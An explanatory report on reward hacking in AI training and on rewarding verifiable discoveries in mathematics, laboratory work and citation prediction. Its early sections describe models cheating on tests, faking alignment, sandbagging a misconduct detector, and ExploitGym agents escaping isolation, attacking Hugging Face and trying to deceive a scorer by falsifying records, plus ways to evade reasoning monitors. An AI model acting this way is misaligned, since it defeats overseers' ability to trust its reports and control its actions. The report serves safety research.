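In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research published an experiment on how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to fool coding tests, then trained it with rewards in programming environments where those tricks worked. As they expected, the model learned to cheat on most tasks. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* lists cooperation with hackers, framing colleagues and pretending to accept its safety training. In one test, hackers offered to free the model from its restrictions if it planted a secret entry point in a customer's system. It declined, but in its reasoning it weighed the chance to escape its safety constraints against the risk of getting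 caught.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model also sabotaged the study. When the researchers asked for help with a tool to detect misconduct, it deliberately wrote a weak one. Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming work.

The researchers reduced the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method they call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated, but its misconduct elsewhere fell dramatically. Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) includes an instruction to cheat because this helps the developers find weak tests, and a warning that "Only dangerously misaligned AIs would ever use egregious reward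 hacks like these." A model that cheats with permission is following instructions, but one that cheats after reading the warning is behaving like the dangerous AI it describes. Training on that second combination may strengthen other behaviour found in text about such AIs.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tested open models for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The models consistently learned to cheat, but misconduct elsewhere varied greatly between runs and models. In the worst run of the main experiments, the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved on few of the other tests, so its average misconduct rate was 12.8%. The researchers found no clear benefit from giving the models permission to cheat, and they agreed in a discussion of the results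 that the low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the benefit of giving models permission to cheat. They trained Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, on 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. Models that learned to cheat without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misconduct, where higher is worse. Models that had permission scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

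The researchers also tried to give the permission in advance. Before reward training, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find faulty tests. The model defended this view when questioned, even in a debate. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had never seen the documents. So a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of what it will learn from cheating. The experiment used one model and a short training run, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

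### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI intended each agent (a running copy of a model) to work alone and without internet access, but many agents got around both restrictions. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

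Impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon found a general way to produce the hidden strings without breaking into the software. But they concluded from a published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained the strings, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer and falsify the records. METR attributes the attack on Hugging Face mainly to agents trying to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the records, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

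This was a test, so no reward was changing the models' weights at the time. The tendency must have come from earlier training or from the situation. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files and scoring code had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The rewards had reinforced this behaviour, which OpenAI says may have contributed to the incident. Some agents refused to take part because the activity was unauthorised or unethical. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR made some edits in response to OpenAI's comments. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

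### Can a model cheat on prediction loss?

A model has far fewer opportunities to cheat in pretraining than in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, it predicts text that somebody else wrote and that it cannot change, so it can lower the loss only by giving the correct next token a higher probability. Exaggerating its confidence raises the average loss. If "cup" follows a phrase 70% of the time and "pot" 30%, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answer that the program scores, and an agent with tools may also be able to reach the files that determine the score.

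A model can still lower its prediction loss by memorising its training text, much as the special-casing program stores three answers. Developers can lower the loss on a particular data set by training on similar text, without making the model better at anything else. A model can also learn bad habits from the text it is trained to predict. The smallest rise in cheating that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured, 32%, was in a model that had previously learned to imitate solutions by reward-trained models. They suggest that this earlier training explains the small rise, perhaps because the model had already learned to cheat to some extent.

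A held-out set exposes memorisation because a stored answer is useless on new text. Hidden tests do the same for programs. If the route-finding program has to handle 20 maps that the model has never seen, the special-casing version fails and gets no reward. This only works while the tests stay hidden, because a model that can see the expected answers and try again can special-case those too. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to reveal hidden tests show that developers need to actively protect them. Hidden tests also don't help against a program that interferes with the scorer, because the scorer will report a pass on any test. Developers can also weaken a held-out set if they compare many versions of a model on it and keep the best, since some of the winner's lead will be luck.

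### Remedies

Developers mostly respond by repairing the tests. When Jose and Stastny removed the known loopholes from their programming problems, the models did not learn to cheat and showed little misconduct elsewhere. Removing loopholes is harder in a large training programme, because developers can only repair those they have found, and more capable models find more complicated ones.

In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, telling a finished model not to exploit particular weaknesses, or giving it a way to stop when it couldn't complete a task, substantially reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Forbidding cheating during training, by contrast, made the misconduct spread in Anthropic's experiment. Permission to cheat during training can also be withdrawn later. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Alibaba models cheated almost every time when the training instructions described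 a loophole, and almost never once the researchers left the description out. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses such permission in Claude's training, as a backstop against cheating that it fails to detect. The drawback is that a model that cheats throughout training gets less practice at the real task.

Another remedy is to have other models read an agent's written reasoning and alert staff to signs of misconduct, as OpenAI does. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it ran those tests without monitors or its ordinary safeguards. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both figures are the company's own estimates, made after it knew what to look for.

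Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the model tried to solve the problem properly in its reasoning but then wrote a final program that cheated. This happened more often when they penalised the model more strongly for drifting from its starting point. Training a model to avoid suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions, so METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train models this way. METR says it would be more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to evade detection.

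OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that judge how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded. These graders reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This addresses the pressure that the 198 unsolved tasks created, and would also matter in research, where some open problems may have no solution. OpenAI has not yet published measurements of how well these graders work.

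## Rewarding inventions that can be checked

A program can test whether a proof is correct or whether code runs faster, and an instrument can test whether an enzyme cuts DNA. Each test could set the reward for a model trying to invent proofs, code or enzymes. The test for proofs is the strictest, but every test misses something scientists care about, and some cost far more than others.

### Proof checkers

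Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user states a claim, such as "the sum of two even numbers is even", then writes the steps of a proof. After each step Lean displays what remains to prove, and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. Checking a short proof takes seconds and needs no human judgement, so Lean can supply a verifiable reward.

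Google DeepMind built its AlphaProof system around this check. Its researchers used a language model to turn about one million ordinary-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements, then trained a network of three billion weights to prove or disprove them. The network lost a point for each step, so shorter proofs scored higher. Many of the translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the network can train on. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. It needed up to three days for a problem, whereas contestants get nine hours for all six.

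A model is rewarded for settling the Lean statement, even if that statement mistranslates the original claim, for example by turning "every positive whole number" into "every whole number". Models can also get the reward by cheating. The Next Web reports that Google DeepMind ran 100 agents on 71 conjectures written in Lean, and 14% cheated after being told not to. One way to cheat is to add the desired conclusion as an axiom, which Lean allows, and then "prove" it in one line. A checker can catch this by listing the axioms a proof uses and rejecting any that were added.

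### Whether a proof is new

In October 2025 senior people at OpenAI, including Kevin Weil, who leads its science team, claimed in posts that GPT-5 had found solutions to several unsolved problems. They deleted the posts after mathematicians quickly pointed out that the model had found existing solutions in old papers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*. Lean would have accepted those proofs because it doesn't check whether a proof is new, so somebody has to search the literature before a proof is rewarded as new.

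Many open problems have also had little attention, so one that has been open for 50 years has not necessarily had 50 years of work. The mathematician Terence Tao made this point after GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős "more or less autonomously". He estimated that the AI tools of the time could solve only one or two per cent of open problems with minimal human help.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a much better-known conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while two equilateral triangles with unit sides, joined along a side, give five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

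In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a paper of nearly 250 pages with results on long-standing problems. The company said at first that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American reports that experts found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing them. So a correct proof of an unproved theorem can still get much of its novelty from other people's work.

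Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gave GPT-6 Astra 68 open problems by Erdős and a fixed budget. The model solved two of them, or 3%. With so few problems, the true success rate on similar ones could be from about 0.4% to 10%. The test is still useful because Epoch chose the problems in advance and counted the failures, while company announcements usually list only successes.

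### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time. At a singularity the speed in the equations becomes infinite, although the fluid's total energy stays finite.

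Quanta Magazine reports that the search used 10,000 agents, running on a model that was not available to the public. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found their answer after about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and roughly 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the argument into Lean and verifying it. This order suggests that the Lean check did not guide the search.

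The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them settles it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved two, known as C and D. Both allow an outside force to act on the fluid. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The institute's rules require publication in an approved academic outlet and then a waiting period, according to TVP World.

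On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code and the written paper do not match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that the code often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the paper does. A derivative measures how fast a function changes. Suppose the paper claims a result for every function whose slope stays below 10, but the code proves it only for slopes below 5. The code then doesn't cover slopes between 5 and 10, where the written argument may have a gap.

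Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who want to learn from the paper cannot rely on the Lean check to confirm the paper's own argument.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over credit that involved questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. The dispute also raised concerns about whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished discoveries. A proof checker cannot settle who deserves credit because it only checks whether a proof is correct.

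### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from its internal model, grouped into 372 families that may each contain a main result, alternative proofs and consequences. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven per family. That ratio only loosely indicates the success rate, since a family need not correspond to one problem. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to Scientific American's reporting in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

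The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two results that did not follow this procedure: one about the Riemann zeta function, and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. It also notes that nobody independent had verified the claims at release.

Corrections began the next day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version by then. The rest depend on human readers, but there are too few specialists to read hundreds of papers quickly.

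The Economist reports speculation that the manuscripts may be a by-product of a training run. An unsolved problem whose solution can be formally checked would be a very hard task with a verifiable reward, and companies are running out of ordinary tests that challenge their models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said in September that a model had resolved more than 100 open problems "in less than a month of training".

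That phrase does not show that the problems were part of the training. Developers often test a model at intervals while they train it on something else, and OpenAI says it posed the problems as an evaluation. The low share of Lean proofs is also weak evidence against the speculation, because a training run needs an automatic check on every attempt. But OpenAI could have used another model to grade written proofs, and it has not published enough about its training to settle the question.

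### Computer science and physics

OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October and asked outside experts to organise the study of some of them. One result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. The input is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition involves three variables, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The task is to decide whether any set of values meets every condition. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

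OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2 to the power of K × n × log log n / √(log n) steps, where K is a constant. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work and the hypothesis is false. But the factor shrinks extremely slowly. If K were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, it would still be 0.97 for a million variables, compared with 1 for trying every combination. The result changes what computer scientists believe about the limits of algorithms, but checking that it is correct does not show whether it will ever make a practical program faster.

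There is strong evidence that the proof is right. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but that bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic later released its own paper, and two outside computer scientists, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler proofs. Lance Fortnow describes these developments in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He had not checked the proof but considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT.

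The second result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium problems is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the first part. It asked five physicists, led by David Gross, to examine a 1,147-page written proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied.

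According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed only that the Lean code, about a million lines long, corresponded to the right problem. Lean had checked the proof's steps. The committee published the code, but the written proof remained private, and the physicists said they did not claim to understand it fully. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubted it would change how physicists work.

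The third result was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture is about how little space a thin needle needs to turn, and mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions. OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could begin to examine it.

Several more claims followed in November, and mathematicians had checked them to very different degrees:

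| Claim | Who announced it, and when | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, 20 November | Independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers, and every step passed |
| A fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, 20 November | A numerical certificate that the proof needs was still unpublished |
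| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem | OpenAI and Anthropic separately, 23 November | Both have Lean proofs, and Anthropic's passed three separate checkers |
| The best possible exponent for multiplying matrices is 2.25 | OpenAI, 24 November | The main claim has a Lean proof |
| A faster method than the fast Fourier transform | OpenAI, 24 November | The main claim has a Lean proof |

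The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he says he doesn't yet fully understand. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was right. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) notes that people still had to confirm that the statement at the top of the file was the real hypothesis, and nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so.

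Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) also found no public record that human mathematicians had fully reviewed the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* adds that neither these proofs nor the new 3-SAT algorithms settle P versus NP.

The matrix paper also contained a result that OpenAI had not announced. Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an intermediate step about how many logic gates a circuit needs to tell whether a list contains duplicates. According to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, this step, if correct, solves a problem open since the early 1970s. In early December nobody had fully verified it. A model rewarded for each accepted proof would earn the same reward for this step as for any routine lemma.

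### When almost every attempt fails

A sparse reward is one that a model almost never earns. Suppose one in 10,000 attempts at a research problem succeeds. A group of 16 attempts then has a 0.16% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁶) of containing at least one success. Under DeepSeek's update rule, the model learns nothing from the other 99.84% of groups. If each attempt took three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, one success would take 30,000 hours on average.

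Easier sub-problems help a great deal. Suppose the proof needs four lemmas, which are smaller results along the way, and the model proves each with probability 1 in 10. It then proves all four in about 1 of every 10,000 attempts. If the trainer poses one lemma at a time, 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Once training has raised each probability to 1 in 2, the model completes the whole proof in about 1 of every 16 attempts, and 64% of groups contain a complete proof.

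Somebody has to find the right lemmas, which is often the hardest part of research. AlphaProof used a partly automatic method for the hardest Olympiad problems. It generated a very large number of variations on the problem, such as special cases and altered versions, and kept training on them until it could prove the original. This accounts for much of the three days. The method works when the system can prove some of the variations and doing so teaches it skills needed for the original, which nobody can guarantee for a famous open problem.

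Rewarding each lemma also lets a model collect points by proving trivial ones. The trainer can reward only the lemmas that a finished proof uses, but then the reward is sparse again. The share of lemmas proved is an unreliable measure of progress. A model that has proved nine of ten lemmas may be nearly done, or the tenth may be false, in which case the approach won't work.

### Programs that score higher

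Some problems have natural partial scores. A program that packs boxes into 104 containers is better than one that needs 110, even if the best possible number is 98. A search can therefore make progress long before it reaches a record.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in 2023, relies on automatic checking. The user supplies an evaluator, a program that runs candidate programs and scores their output. A language model receives some of the best candidates so far and writes a new one. The evaluator scores it, or discards it if it fails to run or breaks the rules. FunSearch stores good candidates for use in later prompts and repeats the cycle up to about a million times.

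FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. An eight-dimensional grid in which every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 has 3⁸, or 6,561, points. A cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line, where lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. The largest previously known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. The result is easy to check because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

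AlphaEvolve, a successor from 2025, can change whole programs and use several scores at once. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. A rule it wrote for assigning jobs in Google's data centres recovered 0.7% of their computing capacity.

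The main weakness of this approach is the evaluator. Cap sets can be checked exactly, but many problems involve continuous shapes or functions, which an evaluator may test at only a limited number of points. Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025 and found that it was good at exploiting such gaps, so they had to make their evaluators stricter. The score also doesn't show why a construction works. People can sometimes work this out by reading the program, which is one reason to search over programs instead of lists of points.

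Both systems search at run time without changing the language model's weights. When a FunSearch run ends, the user has better programs, but the model has learned nothing it can use on the next problem. Training changes the weights, so whatever the model learns from one problem may help with the next. The 2026 mathematical results also differ in how much they relied on search and on training. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a huge search at run time, while a single agent answering a single prompt produced most of the October manuscripts, so their success must have depended more on earlier training.

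### Training on a single problem

Methods from 2026 combine the two by updating a model's weights on one open problem. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues described an example that January in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. They started from an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. The model wrote many attempts at the problem, an evaluator scored them, and reinforcement learning changed the weights before the next round. At the end the researchers kept the best solution, and the final model's performance on other tasks did not matter.

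This changes what the training should aim for. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. The researchers therefore replaced the average with a quantity that favours high scores:

V = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × r))

where r is the reward and β is a positive number. Suppose one way of working always scores 0.5, and another scores 1 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.5 for the first and 0.01 for the second. With β = 10, V is 0.50 for the first and 0.54 for the second, so training prefers the risky method.

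One of their tests was another Erdős problem. Split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups, and count how often each difference occurs between a number in one group and a number in the other. The goal is to find a split that makes the largest of these counts as small as possible. AlphaEvolve had shown that the largest count can be as low as about 0.380924 × n for large n. The new method lowered this to 0.380876 × n for a few hundred dollars. Mathematicians had already proved that it cannot go below 0.379005 × n, so the improvement closed about 2.5% of the remaining gap.

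The result is new and was inexpensive to produce, but the problem suits the method unusually well because every candidate has an exact score, and a slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score. For an open conjecture that can only be checked as right or wrong, the reward would be sparse again.

### Laboratory measurements

No program like Lean can certify a new medicine or material, so the reward has to come from an experiment. In 2023 researchers in Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. Software chose the recipes, and when a recipe failed, it used the result to choose another. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, after trying about 350 recipes.

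In 2024 a group of chemists and materials scientists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Many of the predicted compounds had different metals in separate, orderly positions, but the real products were probably known compounds in which the metals were mixed at random. The automatic analysis did not properly account for this mixing. A reward based on that analysis would have taught a model to make known materials that look like new ones.

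Cost and delay are the other difficulties. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in 198 hours of training, at roughly four cents each. The A-Lab tried about 21 recipes a day, so 5.3 million would take it almost 700 years. More robots would shorten this, but R1-Zero's training also had 10,400 steps, each using the results of the one before. If every step had to wait a day for an experiment, the training would take more than 28 years, however many robots worked in parallel.

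Laboratories therefore do better when they get more from each measurement. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the model used each round's results to design the next. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%. The measurements entered the model's prompt and did not change its weights, so this was search at run time. The result covers one protein and one production system.

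Measurement error matters more with so many trials. If each measurement has a random error of 5% and all 36,000 mixtures are equally good, the luckiest will appear about 20% better than the rest. A laboratory must measure the top scorers again before it rewards them, which adds to the delay.

Periodic Labs, which former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2025, plans to use results from its own automated laboratories as training rewards. A company could also base the rewards on computer predictions that take little computing power, and test only a few of the model's proposals in the laboratory. The model would then learn to exploit errors in the predictions, unless experiments were frequent enough to correct them.

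A measurement also doesn't show who made an invention. The Economist reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that the company had used Claude to discover a potential successor to CRISPR, a widely used gene-editing tool. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the same enzyme system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude.

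An experiment can show whether the enzymes work, but not whether Claude had the idea itself or got it from the researchers' messages. If a company based rewards on such experiments, a model could earn the full reward for repeating a user's unpublished idea. To reward only the model's own contribution, the company would need a record of what the model had read and what people had told it. The company may have no right to use that record in training where it covers users' unpublished research.

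## Rewarding research by its predicted importance

Most research has no quick test of its value. A laboratory can test whether an enzyme cuts DNA, but it may take years to learn whether a new statistical method was worth inventing. Some groups therefore train models on scientists' past judgments, such as citations, conference acceptances and ratings of ideas. These models learn to predict what scientists will value, which may differ from what turns out to be true or useful.

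### Predicting which paper has more citations

In March 2026, Tong and colleagues released a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback. They started with 2.1 million papers posted on the website arXiv by the end of 2024. They paired papers on the same narrow subject from about the same date, and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as the better one.

They kept a pair only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies because the gap of 8 is 40% of 20, but a pair with 100 and 75 does not because the gap is 25% of 100. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

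The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing and picks one. It was trained with GRPO on eight attempts per pair, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 for picking the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise. Citation counts thus served as the answer key for a question that normally has none.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of papers that the judge had not seen in training. The correct choice in each pair had at least twice as many citations as the other paper. The researchers asked about every pair twice, swapping the order, and gave credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score 0. A judge with 30 billion weights scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model from OpenAI, scored 81.6%. That gap is 11 pairs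 in 1,000, which could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, and the judge did better on mathematics and physics.

The judge also did well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. On 904 such pairs, its score rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The gain can't come from memory, because it was about as large on papers from the last four months of 2025, which appeared after the release of the researchers' starting model. But the researchers counted these citations in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. The test shows that the judge can predict early attention, and gives little evidence about whether it can predict long-run importance.

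Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on other measures. Given pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, it picked the one with the higher review score 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8%. This test was fairly easy, because they drew the pairs from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's submissions. On Altmetric scores, which measure online attention, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3%.

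Some of what the judge learned also carried over between fields. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4% to 70.9% on physics, while the version trained on all fields reached 81.2%. Biology supplied little of the training data, but the full judge improved from 65.0% to 70.6% on 160 pairs of biology papers.

Other groups have used different institutional judgments. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes training on research pitches from eight social-science fields, using the standing of journals as the signal. A journal's decision comes sooner than citations, but it reflects the opinions of a few editors and referees.

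### What citations leave out

A paper on a fashionable topic has more potential citers, and a famous author has more readers. The judge does seem to take topic into account. In one printed example, it favoured a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, giving the reason that algorithms stay relevant longer.

Tong and colleagues tried to limit these effects by hiding authors' names from the judge and running controls. One control used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in each pair linked to the same computer science professor and from the same three-month period. Another used 245 pairs with very similar titles and abstracts. Training still raised the scores of the two main judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points, so they learned more than a ranking of famous people and broad topics. The controls can't show that the more-cited of two similar papers was better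 science, and the researchers acknowledge that some bias remains.

They also concede that some important papers attract few citations at first. Steven Weinberg's "A Model of Leptons", from 1967, is a well-known case. It proposed a common theory of electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactivity. Hardly anyone cited it until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft proved that theories of this type give finite answers. Citations then rose sharply. Weinberg shared the Nobel Prize in 1979, and his model became a central part of particle physics.

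Suppose Weinberg's paper had 2 citations at the end of 1970 and another particle physics paper from the same month had 15. The gap of 13 citations is 87% of the higher count, so the pair meets both conditions and the rule labels the other paper "better". A judge in training would then receive a reward of 0 each time it preferred Weinberg's. By the mid-1970s, Weinberg's paper had hundreds of citations. If the other paper had 40 by then, the same rule would label Weinberg's "better".

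Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as the citations it can expect over unlimited time, and by that definition Weinberg's paper has high impact. Their labels, however, use the citations collected so far. This should cause mistakes mostly among recent papers, because a paper from 2010 has had some 15 years to collect citations and one from 2024 only a year or two. Waiting longer would correct the label, but it would not help a judge that has to decide in 1967. The judge reads only the title and abstract, and nobody then knew whether the theory gave finite answers.

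Scientists can also inflate citation counts by citing themselves and one another. Matching papers by field and date does not correct for this, so a model trained on the counts would learn from the inflated numbers. Although a model that proposes ideas cannot arrange citations for itself, it can learn to write abstracts that raise the judge's score.

### An idea generator rewarded by the judge

In their second stage, Tong and colleagues trained such a model to read the title and abstract of a recent paper and propose a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. For each paper, the model writes eight proposals, and the judge compares every pair, 28 in all. A proposal's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or 0.71. The reward is purely relative, so the best of eight poor ideas gets as much as the best of eight good ones.

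The training set contained 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025, which means the model practised on topics that were already popular. The researchers used a judge with four billion weights to set the rewards, although the larger one was more accurate. They then compared each trained generator with its untrained version on 200 papers from the same months and 200 from later in the year. The trained versions won these percentages of the comparisons:

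| Generator | Judge that set the rewards | Papers from January to July | Papers from August to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion weights | Trained on citations | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| 30 billion weights | Not trained on citations | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| 4 billion weights | Trained on citations | 76.5 | 76.0 |

An even match would give 50%. Training with an ordinary language model as the judge, without any citation data, therefore produced 23 of the 31.5 points that the larger generator gained on the earlier papers. Training the judge on citations added the other 8.5.

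Three other models, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and the Chinese model GLM-5, chose the winner by majority vote. Each predicted which proposal would receive more citations if both appeared at the same time. On pairs of real papers this panel was right 84.4% of the time, which the researchers offer as evidence that it is a reasonable measure. But the abstracts of real papers report finished work. A proposal's abstract can freely promise a large effect from work that nobody has done, and the panel has no result to check it against.

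The researchers also compared the larger generator with the same three models. Training raised its average win rate from 30.3% to 54.2%. After training, it beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 more often than not but lost to Gemini 3 Pro. The judging panel included the competing models.

Nobody carried out any of the proposed studies. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write proposals that other models expect scientists to cite, but not whether any of the ideas was right, useful or feasible.

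### Learning one researcher's preferences

Model judges are weaker evidence if their preferences differ from those of scientists. Gu, Lin and colleagues (November 2026) measured this difference in *TIGER* while trying to fit an idea generator to one particular researcher. They collected 400 real requests for research ideas and generated five ideas for each. Two PhD researchers and three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each rated all 2,000 ideas.

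For each of the five raters, they trained a separate reward model to predict that rater's scores. They then tested how often each reward model put two ideas for the same request in the order that a given rater had chosen. Guessing would be right about half the time. For the two people, the percentages were:

| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Agreement with PhD researcher 1 | Agreement with PhD researcher 2 |
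|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
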